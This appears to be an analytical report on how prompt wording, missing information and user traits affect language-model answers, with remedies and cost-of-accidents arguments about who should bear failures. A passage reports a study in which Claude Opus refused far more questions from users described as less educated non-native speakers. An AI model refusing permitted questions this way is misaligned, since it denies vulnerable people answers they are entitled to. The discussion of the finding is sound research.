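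Whether the assistant should ask a clarifying question depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant has misunderstood, a mistake would take an hour to repair, and the user could answer a question in one minute. Guessing would waste 18 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If a mistake would take only a minute to repair, guessing would waste 18 seconds on average, so it would be better for the assistant to proceed and state its assumption.

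Models differ greatly in how often they ask the user for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models that each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks. The tasks lacked some information, and the models had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came about halfway through the work on average, when they might already have acted on a guess.

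Asking for clarification more often doesn't always help. In *LHAW* (2026), a model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that models instructed to ask for clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

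*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how missing information affected five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as they used software tools to carry out 48 tasks. The models succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. The test's design partly explains the low figures, because nobody answered the models' questions and a run that stopped to wait for an answer counted as incomplete.

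Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened if every question the model asked had been answered with the full instructions. When the goal was missing from the instructions, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, still 40 percentage points below the result with full instructions. Because of how they calculated the estimate, the remaining gap comes entirely from runs in which the model never asked a question.

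How often the models asked questions also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. Across the six kinds of incomplete instructions, the same five models asked in 27% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 9–11% with the other three. A deployer's choice of harness therefore affects how often its users get a question instead of a guess.

Fault is harder to assign when the prompt leaves out a rule. When Huang and colleagues left a restriction out of the instructions, the models finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the missing rule in every task they finished. The user can hardly blame the system for not knowing a private preference. But a competent contractor would have assumed a rule against opening somebody else's credentials, or would have asked.

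If most of the people who judged the prompt's clarity would have asked a question before acting, the system was at fault for not asking, even though the user left the prompt unclear. The tester should then check whether the system prompt discouraged questions. If it did, the deployer is responsible. The user bears most of the blame if they ignored the system's question, answered it carelessly, or withheld a fact they knew the task required.

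## What users can do about wording, and which users pay for it

Users can catch more failures by checking answers and following up, but there is little evidence that they can learn which wording will work the first time. Wording is also a bigger problem for some users than others, because typing errors, an emotional tone or second-language English can change a model's answer, and people can't easily avoid these when they ask a question.

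### What fluent users do differently

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in exchange for sharing their chats anonymously. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency with AI on four levels and each task's complexity from 1 to 5, and several models checked the conversations for signs of failure. The figures below leave out about 6,000 conversations from two unusual sources that would have distorted the results.

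| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the user worked with the model to refine the result | under 1% | 93% |
| Average task complexity | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with any sign of failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |

A failure is invisible when the conversation seems to end normally but the user didn't get what they needed. For example, the model may have confidently given a false answer or answered a slightly different question, and the user accepted the answer or left. The most fluent users had more failures partly because they set harder tasks. They also objected when an answer was wrong, which made the failure visible.

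Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives the share of conversations in which a failure passed without any objection. That share was about 21% for the least fluent users and 14% for the most fluent, so fluency probably helps, but even the most fluent users let some failures pass.

When Potts and Sudhof accounted for the task's complexity, its subject and the length of the conversation, more fluent users were more likely to succeed. But their labels overlap, because pushing back on an answer both raises a user's fluency rating and makes a failure visible. Part of the link between fluency and visible failure therefore comes from the definitions. A user whose first answer was good had no reason to push back, and may have been rated less fluent as a result. These users' models are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini.

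Nobody tested whether a different first prompt would have worked in these conversations. The results therefore support the advice to check answers and follow up, but offer little evidence that fluent users choose better wordings. Potts and Sudhof conclude that the user generally "determines whether the failure gets caught". This may well be true, but a user who misses a failure hasn't necessarily caused it.

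The share of highly fluent users was very low and stayed flat over the 27 months of data, while the share of the least fluent users grew. Individuals may still have learned if new users kept arriving, but a deployer can't count on its customers becoming fluent.

Wrong answers are harder to catch when they sound convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared chatbot responses, some right and some wrong. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

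A user who asks a question only once can't see whether different wording would have produced a contradictory answer. Asking an important question again in different words, in a separate conversation, can reveal a contradiction, but the user still needs another way to tell which answer is right.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about chatbots and found that users mentioned validity and reliability problems more than any other risk. Public complaints like these are an incomplete record, because people can only report the failures they notice.

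### Where medical advice broke down

The trial by Bean and colleagues, in which two similar messages about a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice, shows how much can go wrong when ordinary people use a capable model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

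When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

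Some of the loss came before the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, compared with 91–99% when given the full scenario. Many users left out symptoms, and several mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the problem.

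An even larger loss came afterwards. The averages imply that in at least about half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants had to choose among them without medical training. A fuller first message might have produced a better list, but skill at prompting wouldn't have helped them choose from it.

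Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. A company that tested its product only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well the public could use it.

The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at eliciting missing symptoms. The participants also acted out a written scenario, which is easier in some ways than describing one's own pain and harder in others.

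People who know the subject may benefit much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Students with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The gap was widest for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels. None of the students without a model identified it, while 85.3% of those with one did.

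The two trials used different cases and scoring, and nearly all the students had used language models before, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of medical knowledge. But it fits the idea that users benefit from knowing which symptoms matter and which suggestions are plausible, neither of which is a matter of wording.

### Rewording medical questions

Bean and colleagues left the wording to their participants, whereas Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to vary it. The software reworded samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions, in two ways. Lexical changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". Syntactic changes rearranged sentences or substituted related phrases. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models specialised for medicine.

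| Version of the questions | Valid responses | Valid responses that followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98–99% | 97–99% |
| Lexical changes | about 96% | 95–97% |
| Syntactic changes | 93–95% | 90–95% |

The specialised models were no steadier than the general ones. Alkaeed concludes that medical models are "not inherently safe" because small changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice. In one example, a syntactic change led a model to diagnose fluid in the lungs instead of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

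The conclusion may be right, but these figures are weak support for it. On a set of 100 questions, a five-point fall is only about five questions. Alkaeed defines the main measure as the share of valid responses but later calls it accuracy, so it isn't clear how many answers became medically wrong. The software also changed the meaning in at least one of the paper's examples, where "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope". The models are all old, and no patients took part. Patients are far more likely to write "fever" than "pyrexia", so the changes went in the opposite direction from the one that matters most to them.

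### Which users get worse answers

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested changes closer to the way patients write. They altered about 200 medical questions, some addressed to cancer doctors and others from a Reddit forum, and asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model for advice. They ran each version three times and subtracted the change they saw when they repeated the original, to allow for chance.

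| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice about managing at home | Extra errors in which a patient who needed care was told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, emotional language | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

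Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience with computers, and uncertain language to represent people with health anxiety. But a program inserted the typing errors, and a small language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so the altered text may not closely resemble what such patients write.

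In a separate test with simulated conversations, every change, including typing errors, capital letters and a different gender, lowered diagnostic accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points. Because the drops were similar even though the changes were so different, they may have a common cause that has little to do with any particular change.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared models with practising doctors. Advice counted as correct if it matched what at least two of three doctors recommended after reading the original message. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual doctors 90.5%. When the same patients used colourful language, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for a Qwen model. MedGemma, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points.

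A doctor might learn something about the patient's condition from emotional language, which would make different advice reasonable. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of change, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and the other models lost between 1.3 and 14.2, while the doctors gained 0.8. The doctors' figure is biased in their favor because the researchers selected cases on which the doctors were stable. The models' losses are better evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that two messages can get the same recommendation without being medically equivalent.

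How a case is presented affects doctors too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models were more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style, but only the clinicians' decisions shifted when a language model had summarised the case.

The two studies led by Gourabathina also found different harms. In the 2025 study, changes to the writing made models more likely to send patients home. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and the changes often made this worse. So a patient who knows that their writing style affects the advice still can't tell which way to correct for it.

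For writing tasks, a spellchecker would probably not help enough. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on about 191,000 versions of real English requests for help with writing. The models didn't copy misspellings into their answers, but they mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers. Some users may want the model to match their style to a degree, but a person who asks for help with a letter because their English is weak may get a weaker letter for the same reason.

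Answers can also get worse when the question's wording stays the same. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all scored lower on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Advice to write clearly wouldn't have helped these users, since their questions were the same as everyone else's.

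The biographies were exaggerated, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede, and few people describe themselves this way before asking about science. But a chatbot with a memory feature may draw on such details from earlier conversations. The effect also wasn't inevitable, even in 2024, since GPT-4 did not refuse these users more often and its small drops in accuracy on a set of science questions were not statistically significant.

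Evidence on whether a prompt's language affects results is mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. The differences between languages ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian to 2.5 in favour of English. None was statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a moderate English advantage for Grok 4.

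*NaijaFacts* (2026) found clear gaps between languages when it asked AI models for statistics about Nigeria. Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, did best in English and next best in Nigerian Pidgin. They did less well in Hausa and Igbo, which were about level, and worst in Yorùbá. This order matches how well the web represents each language. Two small models adapted for Nigeria did far worse overall and showed the same decline across languages. A Yorùbá speaker could often get a better answer by asking in English, but only if they know enough English to ask the question and understand the reply.

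### What skill and training can achieve

Prompting skill does measurably improve results. Fluent users did better in the WildChat data once task complexity was taken into account, and clear instructions removed much of the variation that Pecher and colleagues saw with minimal prompts. The improvement comes from giving the model the necessary information, checking its answers and correcting it. The evidence for special techniques is weaker. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tried two versions of an elaborate medical prompting method on 36 clinical cases. The method helped three models choose diagnostic tests, the task they had done worst on, but results on other tasks were mixed and sometimes worse. Meincke and colleagues also found that it is hard to know in advance whether a technique will help with a particular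 question.

People also tend to draw the wrong lessons from trial and error. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, an early study by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), people without AI expertise tried to improve a chatbot by editing its prompts. They tried ideas as they came up instead of testing systematically, generalised too readily from the results, and expected the model to take instructions as a person would. Models have improved greatly since then, but the first two habits would still mislead someone who sees a reworded prompt succeed once.

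Training can be cheap, and some evidence suggests that it works. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), participants wrote better prompts and had more successful conversations after learning one of three sets of prompting guidelines. The effects were modest, accounting for about 8% and 9% of the relevant variance. Results did not differ detectably among the three sets, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. An employer can reasonably offer its staff this training, but a company with a public chatbot can't expect every customer to have taken it.

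Newer models plausibly need less prompting skill too, though the direct evidence is thin. In *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), students wrote prompts to guide models along routes. With a model that didn't reason before answering, prompts that spelled out every step were associated with clearly fewer errors (a correlation of −0.44), but students who wrote instructions such as "Go 3 steps down" had already done much of the task themselves. With a reasoning model on another task, prompts that suggested a general strategy were more weakly associated with fewer errors (−0.24). The tasks differed, so the comparison can't show that the newer kind of model needed less help.

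*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that larger models had little to gain from further prompt engineering, but only after someone had carefully written the prompt and checked it with experts. This finding is useful to a deployer that can do this work once for all its customers, but much less useful to members of the public, who would need to start with an expert's prompt.

If newer models do need less prompting skill, there is also less reason than in 2023 to blame the user's prompting when an ordinary, complete question gets a bad answer.

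## Ways to reduce prompt sensitivity and who can apply them

Developers can train a model to respond consistently to prompts that mean the same thing, deployers can add steps before or after the model answers, and users can write more precise prompts and check the answers. Most of these methods help measurably in some settings, but none eliminates prompt sensitivity, and some create new errors.

### Training for the same answer across wordings

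Ordinary training scores the answer to each prompt separately, so it never directly penalises a model for answering two wordings of one question differently. *Position* proposes adding a term for this:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × inconsistency between answers

Training adjusts the model to lower the total, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary loss is still needed because a model that gave the same wrong answer to every wording would be perfectly consistent.

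Sadrieh compared such a penalty with several other methods, using four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others that contained new kinds of task. The simplest method was to train on a shuffled mix of several human-written wordings of each task.

Sadrieh found that the wordings pull against each other during training. A gradient tells the training software which way, and how strongly, to adjust each parameter. In a one-billion-parameter model, at least two wordings pulled in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients, as training normally does, cancelled about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, replaces the average with three steps:

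1. For each wording, set the weakest 20% of the adjustments to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and note the direction of the total.
3. Average only the adjustments that point in that direction.

Suppose three wordings call for adjustments of +5, +3 and −4 to one parameter. The ordinary average is +1.3. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES discards the −4 and adjusts the parameter by +4, the average of the other two. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of the adjustments instead of the weakest and scales up the rest.

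The table gives each model's average score, which measures how much its answers overlap with reference answers. The number in brackets is the variance of that score across wordings of the same question. For comparison, a question answered correctly in nine out of ten wordings has a variance of 0.09.

| Model | Trained on one wording | Trained on shuffled wordings | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
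| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 48.2 (0.128) | 52.2 (0.114) | 50.0 (0.067) |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 51.7 (0.136) | 54.8 (0.124) | 54.1 (0.056) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.4 (0.036) | 65.8 (0.031) | 64.3 (0.026) |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 53.6 (0.032) | 59.9 (0.033) | 55.0 (0.034) |

On the two small models, Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 40–55% compared with shuffled training. But the average score fell slightly and the score with the worst wording barely changed, so some questions with mixed answers presumably became consistently right and others consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined six very unstable questions. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, including one that it always got wrong. The variance measure leaves out questions that the model fails in every wording, so it makes this outcome look better than it is.

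The advantage mostly disappeared on the larger models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a technique that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. That is plausible, but only the larger models used LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of model size.

The consistency penalty produced the lowest variance of any method on the larger Llama model but the highest on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made answers agree on the training tasks but not on new ones.

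Sadrieh also aligned the two small models' internal representations of equivalent prompts, but neither accuracy nor consistency improved. The method had looked promising because Liu and Chu had reduced prompt sensitivity by forcing such representations to coincide.

After this training, the gap between the best and worst wordings still equalled 34–57% of the average score, depending on the model. A big advantage of training is that the developer only has to do it once. Sadrieh's longer runs took six to ten hours on one to four graphics processors, though a frontier model would need far more. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares training with repeated querying for models that score a recorded sequence of actions against a written task. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced the inconsistency but required several queries each time. Adding a consistency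 term to training also reduced it, with no extra queries.

### Rewriting the prompt automatically

A deployer can have software rewrite each request before the main model sees it. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied what a good rewrite should contain. They took 12,000 instructions and had a Gemini model write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. The variants paraphrased the instruction, surrounded it with irrelevant material, changed its style, made it vaguer or added typing errors. A Qwen model answered every prompt, and a Grok model scored the answers from 1 to 100.

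Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less. For each additional point of standard deviation, the average was about 1.08 points lower. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but it is partly arithmetic, because scores that average 95 out of 100 have little room to vary, and a single terrible answer both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation.

They then looked for words that were unusually common in the instructions with high, steady scores. Specialist terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol" stood out, as did explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". They therefore recommend "Validate function parameters" over "Check the inputs". But the analysis compared different instructions, not different wordings of the same instruction, so "algorithm" may just be more common in tasks that the model does well.

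Xie and colleagues' refining agent is a better test because it changes the prompt but keeps the task the same. It replaces general words with specialist ones, then adds directions about method or format. They tried it on 2,000 samples in each of six kinds of task. For code, the standard deviation of a text-overlap score fell from 3.24 to 1.92, or 40.7%. They call the 40.7% a fall in variance, but the variance fell by about 65%. The average score from the model that judged the answers rose from 77.2 to 83.2.

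In creative writing, however, the judge's average score fell from 78.9 to 72.6, and on health questions it fell from 83.5 to 81.5. Xie and colleagues say the answers lost a little stylistic freedom, which they consider acceptable in medicine. But accuracy and relevance make up more than half of the score, so the health answers may have become less accurate or relevant.

Some of the agent's stability also comes from narrowing the request. In one example, the user asks for a Python function that sorts a list. The answers become more alike because the improved prompt specifies QuickSort, a sorting method the user didn't ask for.

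Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much results suffer when a rewrite departs from what the user wants. In December 2023 they asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. For some DALL-E 3 users, GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt, which was the default for software that used DALL-E 3. For the other DALL-E 3 users, the researchers suppressed most of the rewriting.

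DALL-E 3 users beat DALL-E 2 users by 0.0164 on a measure of similarity to the target without the rewriting, but by only 0.0069 with it. The hidden rewriting therefore removed 58% of the newer model's benefit (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed what the person meant. In MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the experiment, co-author David Holtz warned that hidden instructions "can easily conflict with what the user is actually trying to do". The article overstates the result by describing it as a 58% fall in performance, since the figure refers only to the gain over DALL-E 2.

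Copying a picture is a hard test for a rewriter because any detail it adds counts against it. Someone who just wanted an attractive picture might have welcomed the extra detail, but the software can't always determine what the user wants. *WeFair* (2026) gives an example from video search. A person who has recently watched videos of people eating searches for "crepe cake". Their older history contains recipes, so a rewriter could add "how to make" with some justification and still send them to the wrong videos.

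### Asking a clarifying question

When a prompt is ambiguous, the system can ask the user to clarify instead of guessing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when the question came up in normal use. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

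A deployer can use the system prompt to have a model ask users for missing information. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), models used a list of task requirements as a checklist and asked the user for whatever was missing. After ten turns, success rose by about 33 points on incomplete programming problems and 14 points on maths problems.

Developers can also train models to ask better questions. Li and colleagues' method rewards a question by how much more likely the correct answer becomes after the user replies. It separately rewards the model for asking only when the request is ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Beyond a certain number, extra questions often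 didn't improve results or made them worse.

Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded. Two of every three responses broke one of the stated requirements, for example by offering a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

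People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time reading the response, averaging 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% of responses with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Asking how someone wants a lock installed can make an assistant seem likely to get the installation right.

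The experiment fixed the number of errors, but real clarifying questions should reduce it. On these figures, questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of the flawed answers for users to accept fewer of them overall (39/52 = 75%). That seems achievable when a request lacks an essential fact, but less so when the request is already clear.

### Voting and fixing the model version

A deployer can also send several paraphrases to the model and return the most common answer. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested this on sorting questions by the type of answer required. Across 20 equivalent prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. When Liu took a majority vote over ten prompts, average agreement between results rose from 71% to 95% and accuracy rose by about 9%. Each vote requires ten model calls instead of one. Liu drew the groups of ten from only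 20 prompts, so they may have overlapped, which would inflate the agreement.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If three paraphrases each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 90% of the time, but if each succeeds only 40% of the time, that falls to 35%. Liu found that on a fact-checking task the models often made the same mistake whatever the wording, which voting can't correct.

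Errors are rarely independent, either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, which was meant to reduce the correlation, didn't help. Voting over a few attempts can even make results worse. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three runs roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

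Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as labels or numbers, so it doesn't work for a letter or a travel plan. Self-paraphrasing, in which the model answers once with all the rewordings in its prompt, avoids that problem, but it made several models answer wrongly more often. Longer reasoning also usually improves reliability, though not for every model.

If the developer offers fixed versions of the model, the deployer can also stay on one and rerun a set of real customer requests before moving to a new one. This prevents an update from breaking a working prompt unnoticed, but it does not make the current version less sensitive to wording. It also delays improvements, such as the better results Jahani and colleagues got when they ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 without rewriting them. The developer may also eventually withdraw the old version.

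### What users can do themselves

Users can say precisely what they want, state the format and constraints, and add facts the system can't know. This worked well in the image experiment, where about half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from the model and half from users adapting to it by writing prompts that were 24% longer. These users had no training, but they could see the target beside every attempt, so they knew at once whether a change had helped. A patient asking about symptoms can't check answers this way.

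The best phrasing also often differs between models. In Sadrieh's tests, two small models shared the same best wording on only about 30% of the datasets.

Running a prompt again exposes errors due to chance, but getting the same answer eight times amounts to far fewer than eight independent confirmations. Checking the answer is more useful, though slow and imperfect. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who got no clarifying questions spent about 160 seconds on each response, including the time to request changes. Even with the list of requirements beside the response on the screen, they identified the planted error in only 38% of the flawed responses.

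### What each remedy costs

Even a little time spent rewording prompts adds up across many users. If one million users each spend five minutes a month on it (an assumed figure), together they spend about 83,000 hours a month, roughly the working time of 520 full-time employees. A remedy that saved each user one of those minutes would save almost 17,000 hours a month.

| Remedy | Who applies it | Cost per use | Error that remains |
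|---|---|---|---|
| Training for consistency | Developer | None after training | Consistently wrong answers, and a large gap between best and worst wordings |
| Automatic rewriting | Deployer | At least one extra model call | Rewrites that change the request; 58% of an upgrade's benefit lost in the image test |
| Clarifying questions | Deployer, helped by the developer's training | The user's time to answer, and an extra turn | Unasked questions, and less careful users, who accepted 52% of flawed answers |
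| Voting over ten paraphrases | Deployer | Ten times the running cost | Errors that most wordings share |
| Fixing the model version | Deployer | None, but retesting before each change | All the sensitivity of that version |
| Precise terms and instructions | User | Perhaps minutes of writing | Differences between wordings that are equally clear |
| Repeated runs | User | One more answer to wait for and read each time | Errors the model makes every time |
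| Checking the answer | User | About 160 seconds in one experiment | 39% of flawed answers accepted unchanged |

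## Who should bear the burden of reliability

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which sets out one of the best-known theories of accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated it as "axiomatic" that the law should mainly reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, describes the practical rule that follows, which is to hold responsible the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

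### The cheapest way to prevent a wrong answer

People can reasonably disagree about who is best placed to prevent an AI system's failures. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the information. As a starting point, the paper suggests that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, and users to prevent deliberate misuse.

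Bad answers to honest prompts are sometimes predictable, and they rarely result from deliberate misuse. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions about leases each month. For one reason, 3% of the answers are wrong, and each wrong answer costs the user $40, for a total loss of $120,000. Users' time is worth $20 an hour, and each precaution in the table would prevent the whole loss. All these figures are invented.

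| Reason for the wrong answers | What users could do for each question | Monthly cost | What the deployer could do | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users leave out a fact they know matters | Spend 10 seconds adding it | $5,600 | Have the chatbot ask, which takes each user 30 seconds | $16,700 |
| Users leave out a fact they don't know matters | Spend 10 minutes finding out what matters | $333,000 | Have the chatbot ask, as above | $16,700 |
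| The wording is unlucky | Spend 5 minutes trying other wordings | $167,000 | Test the system and correct it | $20,000 |

Users can avoid an error most cheaply only when they know that the missing fact matters. When the error comes from unlucky wording, their precautions would cost more than the expected harm. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed and Posner quotes, a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Trying other wordings costs each user $1.67 and avoids an expected loss of $1.20 (a 3% chance of losing $40), so a user who doesn't try them isn't careless.

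The user should take more care when more is at stake. If a wrong answer cost $4,000, the expected loss would be $120, and taking five minutes would be worthwhile. But the higher stakes also make the deployer's $20,000 of testing a better investment.

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a forum post, argues that some people will always misuse a widely available product, even if each of them could easily take care and would suffer badly from a mistake, so only the design can prevent the resulting harm. A commenter replied that the victim, being much closer to the harm, is often the one who can avoid it most easily. That is true of a tenant who can check an AI's answer by rereading the lease, but not of a patient who can't check advice about a headache.

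### Losses that aren't worth preventing

If the lease chatbot answered only 100 questions a month, unlucky wording would cost its users $120. Nobody should spend $20,000 to prevent that, so under a pure cost rule the loss stays with the three people who got wrong answers.

Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, asks why victims should bear such losses when they didn't cause them and everyone else benefits from the decision not to spend more on prevention. Calabresi proposed spreading the losses, for example through insurance. The deployer could do the same by compensating the three users and adding $1.20 to the price of every question.

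Posner objects to counting a victim's lack of compensation as a cost in its own right, because compensation only moves money from one person to another. He is right that this transfer doesn't change the total loss, but Coleman is asking who should bear the loss, which can't be determined from the total.

Coleman also objects to treating accidents mainly as costs. On Coleman's view, people owe each other duties of care, and someone who breaches such a duty and causes harm owes repair to the person they wronged, a principle philosophers call corrective justice. Suppose a developer knows that its model gives opposite advice about chest pain depending on how the question is phrased, and hides this. On this view, the developer has wronged a patient who gets the bad advice, even if someone else could have prevented the harm at lower cost. Coleman earlier helped build the cost-based view and now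 regards that as a mistake.

Corrective justice is better than cost at explaining why a harmed patient has a claim against a particular company. But applying it requires deciding how much testing a developer owes its users, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide that without considering what the testing costs.

### What each party knows

Developers and deployers can test many wordings, but only the user knows what the answer is for and how much a mistake would matter. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that deployers and users know more about how people use a system, but warns that rules aimed at them can shift the work to people without the resources or incentives to do it.

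*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study those incentives. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe action and a risky one that might harm a client, and an AI system recommends one of them. With probability *ρ* the system has sound information and is right. Otherwise its recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so if *ρ* is 0.8, the system is right 90% of the time. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination (a confident but false answer) with probability *m*. The developer can pay to raise *ρ*, but the expert can't see whether the developer has done so.

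If the expert is liable for the harm, they check exactly as much as is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see.

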